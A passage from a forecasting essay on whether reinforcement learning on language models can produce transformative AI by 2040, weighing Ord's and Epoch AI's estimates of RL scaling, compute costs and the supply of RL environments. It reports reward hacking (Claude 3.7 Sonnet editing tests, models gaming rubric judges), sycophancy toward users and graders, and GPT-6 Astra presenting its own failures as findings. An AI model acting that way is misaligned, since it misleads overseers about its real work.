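A forecast should not penalise B for the 30,000 to 1 ratio. A fixed handicap only delays progress, and RL made its gains of 2024 and 2025 in spite of it. The handicap matters more if it grows, as it does when rollouts get longer. That is a problem because the decisive ability in this forecast is carrying out a research project over weeks. One verdict per project would teach a model very little, so developers would need intermediate checks, training on shorter tasks that generalises to longer ones, or a way of learning from more than the final result. The last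 of these could turn a B system into a C system. How quickly returns diminish is an empirical question. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separately estimates that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match a 100-fold increase in inference.

This justifies a small reduction in B's weight. The weights were 31% for A, 28% for B, 31% for C and 10% for D. If, again for illustration, a forecaster judges the evidence on long rollouts and uneven transfer to be 10% less likely under B than under the others, Bayes' rule gives 32%, 26%, 32% and 10%. The part of D that consists of RL from scratch, without any text, deserves a larger cut, but most of D consists of other approaches, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

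The argument is more relevant to what a B system would be like. Its abilities would probably be uneven, and strongest in the skills a lab had built tasks for and in related ones. High scores on those tasks would be weaker evidence of general ability than the same scores from a better base model. Forecasters also shouldn't count on B to make up for a slowdown in pretraining, since RL needs a base model that sometimes succeeds at the task. Bad news about pretraining should lower the chance they give to transformative AI by 2040 through B as well as A.

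## Estimating what more RL compute buys

The gain from spending more on RL depends on the slope of RL's scaling curve, which the number of bits per rollout doesn't determine. A flat curve would be a more serious problem for B than a fixed disadvantage, because each further gain would require multiplying the spending. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated the slope from the few training curves OpenAI had released and concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

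### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against the compute the model uses to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could still tell that each is logarithmic and covers a factor of about 100.

Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added an average of 30 percentage points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord treats RL's gain per tenfold increase as half of inference's, so RL needs four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute, to gain the 60 points that inference gains with two.

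The unrounded figures give a factor of about 4,300. A longer curve from OpenAI's launch of o3, on another version of AIME, gives about 7,400. In that chart, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, three from o1's training and one from o3's. Ord's 10,000 is therefore a little high, but the charts support a figure in the thousands.

If RL's slope is half of inference's, matching the gain from a given increase in inference takes the square of that increase in RL. Ten times more RL would then raise scores about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord checked this against finished models and found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. o3 also needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on tests of software repair and science. This also fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times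 as much RL as o3, but Ord inferred that factor from the pattern, so the comparison adds little evidence.

The slope for inference is based on more data. Ord finds a similar climb from 20% to 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, although some models level off earlier on some tests.

Longer rollouts could explain why RL's slope is so shallow. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many updates. That alone could halve the slope. Developers would also have some control over the slope, because they can limit the length of rollouts.

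Longer answers also account for much of what RL achieved. In an earlier comparison, Ord found that RL made the first reasoning models somewhat better at a fixed length of thought, but the larger gain came from letting them use chains of thought about 30 times longer. Training those models cost perhaps 1% more than training their base models, but running them with the longer chains of thought cost 30 times more per answer.

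### From a benchmark to a GPT-sized jump

To put the slope in familiar terms, Ord asks how much more RL compute would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that 100 times more training is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference. Matching that with RL takes 1,000², or one million, times more RL compute.

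Ord calls this estimate an educated guess, and small errors in the slopes change it greatly. If matching a tenfold increase in inference compute took 1.5 tenfold increases in RL compute instead of two, a GPT-sized jump would need about 32,000 times more RL compute. If RL's slope matched inference's, the jump would need 1,000 times more.

The exchange rate between RL and inference also applies only to tasks a model can already do with enough thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve on those tasks. But RL also enables tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's software tasks. The decisive ability in this forecast, carrying out a research project over weeks, may well be one of them. The millionfold figure is therefore a poor guide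 to how much RL that ability would require, and the true amount could be lower or higher.

### What ten times more RL costs

Scaling RL looked compute-efficient in 2024 and early 2025 because RL started with so little compute. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1 + r to 1 + 10r times pretraining compute.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for R1-Zero, the best-documented starting point, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. This supports the suspicion that Epoch AI's figure of 20% for R1 was too high, though R1 went through further rounds of RL. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart suggesting that its RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord didn't know the shares for o1 and o3, so he used 1% and 10% as illustrations.

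| Starting point | RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (Ord's illustration) | 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| o3 (Ord's illustration) | 10% | 1.8 times |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | 5.5 times |
| Ten times more RL than Grok 4 | About 1,000% | 9.2 times |

For Grok 4, the total rises from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by nearly ten. Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He calculates that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 with five data centres, each as large as the original, and use five years'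 worth of the world's electricity.

He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the same point. Another tenfold increase in RL compute might give them one more jump in reasoning, but that would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

The conclusion depends less on the slope than the millionfold figure does. The next table assumes that RL and pretraining start with equal compute, that pretraining compute stays fixed, and that the total grows fourfold a year, which is roughly the recent trend.

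| Tenfold increases in RL needed to match one in inference | RL needed for a GPT-sized jump | Total training compute | Time at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 9.5 years |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times | 16,000 times | 7 years |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 500 times | 4.5 years |

Even the most favourable row is expensive, and nobody could sustain the growth in the top row with anything like today's chips and power supply. A forecaster who expects B to succeed soon therefore can't rely on larger RL budgets alone.

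Ord's exchange rates also imply that developers should have returned to pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling either one tenfold raises total training compute by a factor of 5.5. But by his figures, scaling pretraining by a factor of about 2.2 gives the same improvement as scaling RL tenfold, and raises the total by a factor of only 1.6. This conclusion assumes that pretraining can still improve, which looked doubtful when he wrote, and that it can substitute for the skills RL teaches.

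### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

Without relying on any estimate of the returns to RL, Epoch AI had predicted in May 2025 that the rapid growth in RL compute would soon end. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. Once RL took up a large part of the training budget, its growth would have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought this could happen within a year or so.

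The timing of the slowdown depends on the gap between RL compute and the compute of the largest training runs. Those runs already used more than 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times the figure of about 6 × 10^23 that Epoch AI estimated for R1's RL. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, RL would close the gap in 7 to 11 months. If the leading models were instead near R1-Zero's 3.75%, or about 10^23 FLOP, the gap would be nearly 1,000 times and would take 9 to 15 months to close. So even a large error in the starting point would move the slowdown by only a few months.

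Developers intended to close the gap. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as writing in January 2025 that companies were working quickly to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch AI said that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute grows more slowly, or earlier if suitable training problems run short. But it also said that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

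### Predictable curves with movable ceilings

When Epoch AI made that forecast, it knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. Khatri and colleagues filled part of the gap that October with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, minus 1,000 that the researchers held back for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The researchers then fitted its average pass rate R to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

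R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and s determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and s is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% with ten times that compute, but another tenfold increase adds only 3 points. A method that raised the ceiling to 70% would put the model at 65% with ten times C_mid, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

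The curves predicted longer runs well. In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. The forecast for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, also held when they extended its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of their best recipe, ScaleRL, suggested that estimates of the ceiling are accurate to about 2 points.

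The ceilings imply that adding RL compute can't improve a model indefinitely, which is a worse outlook than if Ord's straight line continued. But each ceiling applies only to a fixed model, data set and method, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the update formula also raised it considerably, as did longer rollouts, though these slowed progress at first.

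Many other popular adjustments only made training reach about the same ceiling sooner. Once the researchers had combined their best choices in ScaleRL, reversing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling, so the gains from separate improvements don't simply add up.

Llama-4 Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A better base model can therefore save more RL compute than most changes to the RL method, which again links B to progress in pretraining.

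In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI used this study to argue that his slope is not fixed. ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and Epoch AI expects that better methods and more varied tasks have since improved the returns. Doubling RL's slope in Ord's calculation would cut the increase in RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump from a millionfold to a thousandfold. Epoch AI cautions that Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI, so their ratio may not apply to o3.

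Its other criticism is that Ord's data are thin. He read the slopes off a few points on charts with missing numbers, and outsiders don't know training details that could affect the slopes. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact value of 10,000, but a weaker reason to expect RL to scale well, since better data could also reveal a worse slope.

A more recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), argues that a simpler curve is enough for most purposes:

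R(C) = R₀ + k log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute and k is the gain for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. According to this study, the S-shaped curve usually levels off only late, at amounts of compute far beyond most researchers' budgets. Both curves fit the measured range almost perfectly. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

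In the long run, one formula levels off while the other keeps rising until the score reaches 100%. Experiments that double or triple the compute can't show which is right at much larger scales. Ord's millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so his calculation and any optimistic alternative both extend curves far beyond where anyone has tested them.

### Falling inference costs

If RL works mainly by making longer answers useful, its gains come with an added cost every time the model is used. Ord regards this cost as lasting, but Epoch AI replies that it falls quickly for any given task.

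In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five to tenfold a year. It falls because smaller models learn from the reasoning of larger ones, developers train models to think more concisely, and software and chips improve.

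Some of this trend may be misleading. Small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and Epoch AI suspects that a model below some size can't be a good general agent however it is trained.

For transformative AI, inference costs are best compared with the cost of human work, a point Epoch AI credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Suppose the first AI that can replace a top researcher costs 100 times as much as the person. Its cost would match the researcher's after two years if prices fell tenfold a year, or after almost three if they fell fivefold. High inference costs would then delay B's effect on the world by only a few years. They would matter more if each new generation needed another hundredfold increase, because falling prices would never offset the rising cost of the newest systems.

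### How the forecasts did in 2026

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the best public evidence of how much compute developers went on to use. IT之家 attributes this disclosure to Kaplan and reports that many of the models took far less. The figure covers all training, so it gives only an upper limit on the compute used for RL.

That is enough to judge Epoch AI's main forecast. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months after R1's release in January 2025, it would have grown more than 500,000-fold by December 2026. Even starting from R1-Zero's 10^23 FLOP, it would have passed 10^28 FLOP. RL for most of Anthropic's new models used less than a hundredth of that, so RL compute did stop growing that fast. It is harder to tell whether growth settled at fourfold a year.

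An older figure gives a rough check on total compute. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At Epoch AI's conversion of about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, $30 million would have paid for 1.5 × 10^25. A 2026 model just under 10^26 FLOP would have used almost seven times as much, an increase that takes about 17 months at fourfold annual growth. Many used far less, so compute for a typical Claude model probably grew more slowly than fourfold a year.

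Kaplan's statement covers most models, and the exceptions could include the most capable ones. It also covers only the training runs for released models, and Anthropic may have spent much more on experiments or on larger models that produced training data for smaller ones. The disclosure is therefore better evidence about the cost of a typical model than about the total cost of progress.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-times speed-up in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October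 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI was therefore right about compute and right to allow that progress might continue anyway. Ord's prediction that developers would soon be unable to scale RL cheaply also fits what is known, though a published breakdown of a leading 2026 model's training would be a much better test. His further suggestion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, has held up less well. It assumed pretraining would remain stalled, but pretraining recovered in 2026, and OpenAI credits its own recovery partly to investment in compute.

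### Poor returns to compute and better methods

Ord's charts support the claim that RL compute scales poorly, meaning that a developer who keeps the same method and uses ten times more compute gets a modest improvement. The charts mostly track individual models during training, so they can't establish the separate claim that RL methods have stopped improving.

The o3 chart implies a gain of about 15.5 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If compute grows tenfold every four months, the model gains about 47 points a year, until it has no problems left to solve. If compute grows fourfold a year, it gains only about 9. Methods would have to become about 250 times as efficient every year to make up the difference. That seems implausible, so gains from RL on tasks like these should have slowed from their pace in early 2025. But if methods became ten times as efficient in a year,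 the model would still gain about 15 points with no extra compute.

The 2026 record is hard to reconcile with the claim that methods stopped improving. Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in compute, so its methods must have improved somewhere. METR's finding doesn't show which stage of training improved, but Claude Fable 5.2 slightly outperformed the unreleased August model though the two had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that later training was still getting better. This is only one comparison, and it doesn't separate the different kinds of later training.

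The slowdown in RL compute is evidence against paradigm B, and the signs of better methods are evidence for it. These roughly cancel, so the illustrative weights can stay at 32% for A, 26% for B, 32% for C and 10% for D. These weights already include the recovery of pretraining, which would favour A.

A forecaster who thinks nearly all the improvement in 2026 came from pretraining might consider this evidence 20% less likely under B than under the other candidates, lowering B to 22%. One who thinks better RL explains much of the improvement might consider it 10% more likely, raising B to 28%. The range is narrow because Ord's estimate is mainly about how soon a B system could arrive. The estimate should matter more for a 2030 deadline than for a 2040 one, because the later deadline gives better methods and cheaper compute ten more years to make up for a shallow slope.

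## Judging whether checkable tasks will run out

Training with more compute or better methods still requires suitable tasks, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that these might run short. That worry combines four claims: too few tasks have answers a program can check, environments for them cost too much to build, models exploit the checkers, and skill on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work. The last claim matters most for B, because if skills do carry over well, developers don't need an environment for every job and a shortage in some fields does little harm.

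### How an RL environment works

An RL environment consists of a starting state, the actions a model can take and a way of scoring the result. An agent needs software to act on, but a competition problem hardly needs an environment because the model only has to write an answer.

To make a coding task, a developer might take a working calendar app and remove one feature, such as repeating events. The developer puts the rest into a container, a package of files and software that runs the same way every time, and tells the model to add the feature. The model can read files, edit code and run the app. When it finishes, a script runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that a weekly meeting appears every week, and others check that the rest of the app still works. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

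Office tasks take more work to set up. Suppose the task is to remind customers about overdue invoices. The developer makes working copies of an email program and an accounting system and fills them with invented records, including twelve overdue invoices, two of which the customers dispute. The developer then instructs the model to send a reminder for each undisputed overdue invoice. A script checks the outbox and gives a reward only if the model emailed the right ten customers, stated the correct amounts, and emailed nobody else.

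The script can't check whether the emails are tactful, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, and have another language model grade the emails against it. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, so an email that earns 8 points out of 10 gets 0.8. Some mistakes are serious enough to cancel the points earned elsewhere. In a legal benchmark covered by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a made-up citation or any other significant factual mistake reduces the main score to zero.

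Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and AJ (2025) write in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that an environment has to respond quickly, recover from crashes, handle many rollouts at once and stop the model from escaping or overloading the machine. It also has to resemble the real system it simulates. For a banking website, according to Kantrowitz, developers have to build almost every step a user could conceivably take.

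### The supply of checkable tasks

Counting tasks is a misleading way to measure the supply. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen3 models, and their reasoning improved noticeably. But Patel and AJ point out that each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as it could manage. Finding such problems takes a lot of filtering and many trial attempts.

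Tasks also become less useful once a model can reliably solve them, so developers need harder ones as the model improves. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group will succeed 85% of the time.

Models can help produce checkable tasks in mathematics and programming. A model can remove a feature from any well-tested program to create a task whose solution already exists. The supply is even larger in formal mathematics, because a proof checker can test an attempted proof of any precisely stated theorem.

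Many jobs that look uncheckable also have checkable parts. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI could automate software engineering without generalising beyond verifiable tasks, even though nobody can verify a whole company. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, largely agrees, and adds that the class of verifiable tasks grows considerably if it includes the components of larger tasks and their combinations. (Zvi is the blogger cited earlier as thezvi.)

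The claim that too few tasks are checkable is therefore weak for software and mathematics. It is stronger for work whose results take months to appear, where the difficulty is usually in repeating the task often enough to train a model on it.

### Why a task must also be repeatable

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Coding fits well because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a calendar app.

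Patel uses this to explain why progress in computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) lagged behind coding. Computer use is easy to verify, because a program can check whether the right item was ordered. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. The alternative, cloning sites and applications such as Amazon, Gmail and Slack, took a lot of human labour. Patel mentions two other causes. Pretraining data contain much less good material that combines text and images, and video quickly fills a model's context window (the amount of material it can process at once).

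Patel and AJ add that anti-bot defences appear sporadically, which makes failures hard to diagnose, and that browsers and virtual machines must stay stable during tasks that last hours.

The lag has since narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes OSWorld 2.0 as a benchmark of multi-step computer tasks that span several programs and are far more complicated than the original OSWorld's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on it at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Patel had expected rapid progress once models could build faithful clones themselves. The scores fit that prediction, but they don't show that clones caused the improvement.

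An election, a lawsuit or a new company may take years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see what made the difference. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. With only one attempt, the reward always equals the average, so the method gets no training signal. Other RL methods train a second model to predict the reward and compare the actual reward with that prediction, but they would still need many such cases to separate skill from luck.

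Some areas of science have the same problem. Patel notes in the introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. A checker that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured the wrong theory for decades.

### What environments cost

*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the revenue of the industry that supplies expert data and environments at billions of dollars a year, and predicts tens of billions soon. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all labs together spent $10 billion a year on tasks, that would be about 25% of what Anthropic spends on compute at that rate, so cost does not yet stop developers from building more tasks.

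The cost of building environments affects which skills are worth training. Suppose a set of environments for one skill costs $10 million. That is 10 cents a session if people use the skill in 100 million sessions, but $10,000 a session if they use it in only 1,000. Developers can therefore afford environments for common office work, but not for the many rare problems that experienced employees also handle.

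Two developments should lower the cost of building RL environments. In October 2026, Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, open-sourced AgentEnv, the framework Scale uses to build all its RL environments. Coding models can also do more of the construction. Patel notes that a model that rebuilds a complex application from scratch produces a new environment and gets useful coding practice at the same time.

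Patel also asks whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a fully general intelligence. Cost would be a serious obstacle if it took that much, but the amount needed depends on how far skills carry over to other tasks.

### Exploited checkers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests in a coding task so that its faulty code would pass. In an older experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead. Patel and AJ use these examples to show that designers often discover a loophole only after the agent has found it.

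For B, the immediate problem with reward hacking is that it wastes training, especially on hard tasks, though it may also be a sign of misalignment. If a model solves a task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and finds a way to fool the checker once in 200, five of every six rewarded rollouts are exploits. RL makes both kinds of rollout more likely, so the model mostly learns to cheat. On an easier task with an honest success rate of 50%, the same loophole would account for only about 1% of rewarded rollouts.

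Developers can repair many loopholes. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Formal mathematics has the most reliable checkers, because persuasive wording can't get an invalid step past a proof checker. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### Rubrics and model judges

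Developers increasingly rely on rubrics for work without a single right answer. Patel and AJ describe several cases. OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for answers to health questions. It trained its Deep Research agent on a mix of tasks with known answers and tasks where a model graded the answers against a rubric. To teach its reasoning models when to refuse a request, it used only synthetic data and a model judge, and reported that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Alibaba's later RL for Qwen3 covered more than 20 domains, with rewards from fixed rules, model judges with a reference answer, and model judges without one.

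So RL clearly can work without a conventional checker. It is less certain whether RL can keep improving a model for as long as it can with a proof checker, because the model is optimising against another model's assessments.

In September 2026, Scale Labs reported that a model trained on rubric scores can learn to game its judge, so its scores keep rising while the true quality of its work falls. The researchers introduced rubric dropout, a one-line change that adds almost no overhead and reduces the gaming but doesn't eliminate it. The name comes from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

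A judge that prefers the wrong things is harder to fix. GPT-4o came to flatter its users partly because OpenAI trained it on their preferences. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to confirm a cause. A more worrying result comes from Epoch AI's November test of real work, in which models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with that bias would reward a model for staying as it is.

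### Transfer to other work

The labs are betting that practice on thousands of different tasks will teach a model to plan, recover from errors and learn new skills during a session. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked whether RL is meant to teach particular skills or the ability to learn, and noted that there was no public scaling law for RL to help settle the question. In Zvi's summary, Amodei answered that models already generalise a good deal beyond the tasks they train on. Zvi agrees that this often works, though less well than on the tasks themselves.

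The experiments on small open models described earlier gave mixed results. Training on other fields did little to improve the models' performance on logic puzzles and questions about tables. Scale AI's head of product for environments told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation but that it has "fundamental limitations".

Frontier models offer more impressive examples, but it is much harder to isolate the cause. OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although Patel and AJ say that OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2's skills extended to robot tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it on.

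That is a large gain on simulated robot tasks, which are very different from office work and code, so it counts against the view that RL improves only what it trains. But Fable 5.2 also had better vision, and its base model may have contributed to the gain. The robot also either completes its task or doesn't, so the result shows transfer between subjects but provides little evidence of transfer to work that requires judgement.

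Patel thinks skills may transfer particularly poorly from short tasks to long ones. He bases this on Amodei's remark that models can get worse when used with longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and that seems right, since a model could struggle with a long context for technical reasons even if its planning skills transferred well.

### Mathematics and office work in 2026

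Mathematics shows how much AI can do when its answers can be checked. Zvi's *AI #189* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours per problem on its most expensive tier of compute. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same issue calls AI models remarkably bad at writing.

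Pachocki credits OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs largely to lower pretraining loss, so these proofs are not purely a success for RL. They also don't imply similar ability outside mathematics. Patel once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

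Epoch AI's test of real work is the best evidence on the other side, because it applies the standards the institute uses for its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and measured what share of those standards the output met. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and every output would have needed revision or been rejected.

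Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

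The failure on every task sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. A test that drops tasks once models pass them will always show models failing. The averages are more informative, and scores on other measures of realistic work have risen too.

| Measure | Who judges | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
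| Epoch AI's work tasks, best model | Staff, against a rubric | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, best model | Human evaluators | 2.5% (at release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | OpenAI's estimate | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

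The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures the share of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, in which evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the gain isn't due to the models alone. The OpenAI figures are from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

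In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which frontier agents conducted open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than those trends predicted.

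The gap between checkable and open-ended work can grow even when models improve quickly at both, if they improve faster at checkable work. For a forecast with a 2040 deadline, the rate of improvement on open-ended work matters more than the size of the gap. The table gives little reason to think that open-ended work has stalled, but it can't show whether models will match the best researchers, and the criteria they still fail may be the hardest.

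Some results will take longer to judge. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. The planning is impressive, but whether it works depends on customers' decisions, which no rubric can provide in advance.

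### Is AI research checkable enough?

The example forecast is about AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, so a B system needs to do AI research, not win elections or run companies. Much of that research produces numerical results that a program can check, such as whether a new training method lowers loss or whether a piece of code runs faster. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divided the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it.

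Patel argues that repeatable tasks are scarce, but Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. The two views are compatible if AI research is one of the fields that developers can build training environments for.

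Partial automation would also ease the bottleneck, because AI systems could build environments, find loopholes in checkers and design methods that learn from fewer examples. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent Anthropic's research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

The parts of research that are hard to automate could still limit the gain. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if the 80% took no time, the factor would be only 5. With a speedup of that size, a lab could make very rapid progress without a system that replaces its best researchers.

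OpenAI's figures suggest that difficulty in checking results is only part of what makes research hard to automate. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. That code is fairly easy to test for speed and correctness, so the low success rate probably reflects the difficulty of the work more than the lack of a checker. More RL might well help agents write such code.

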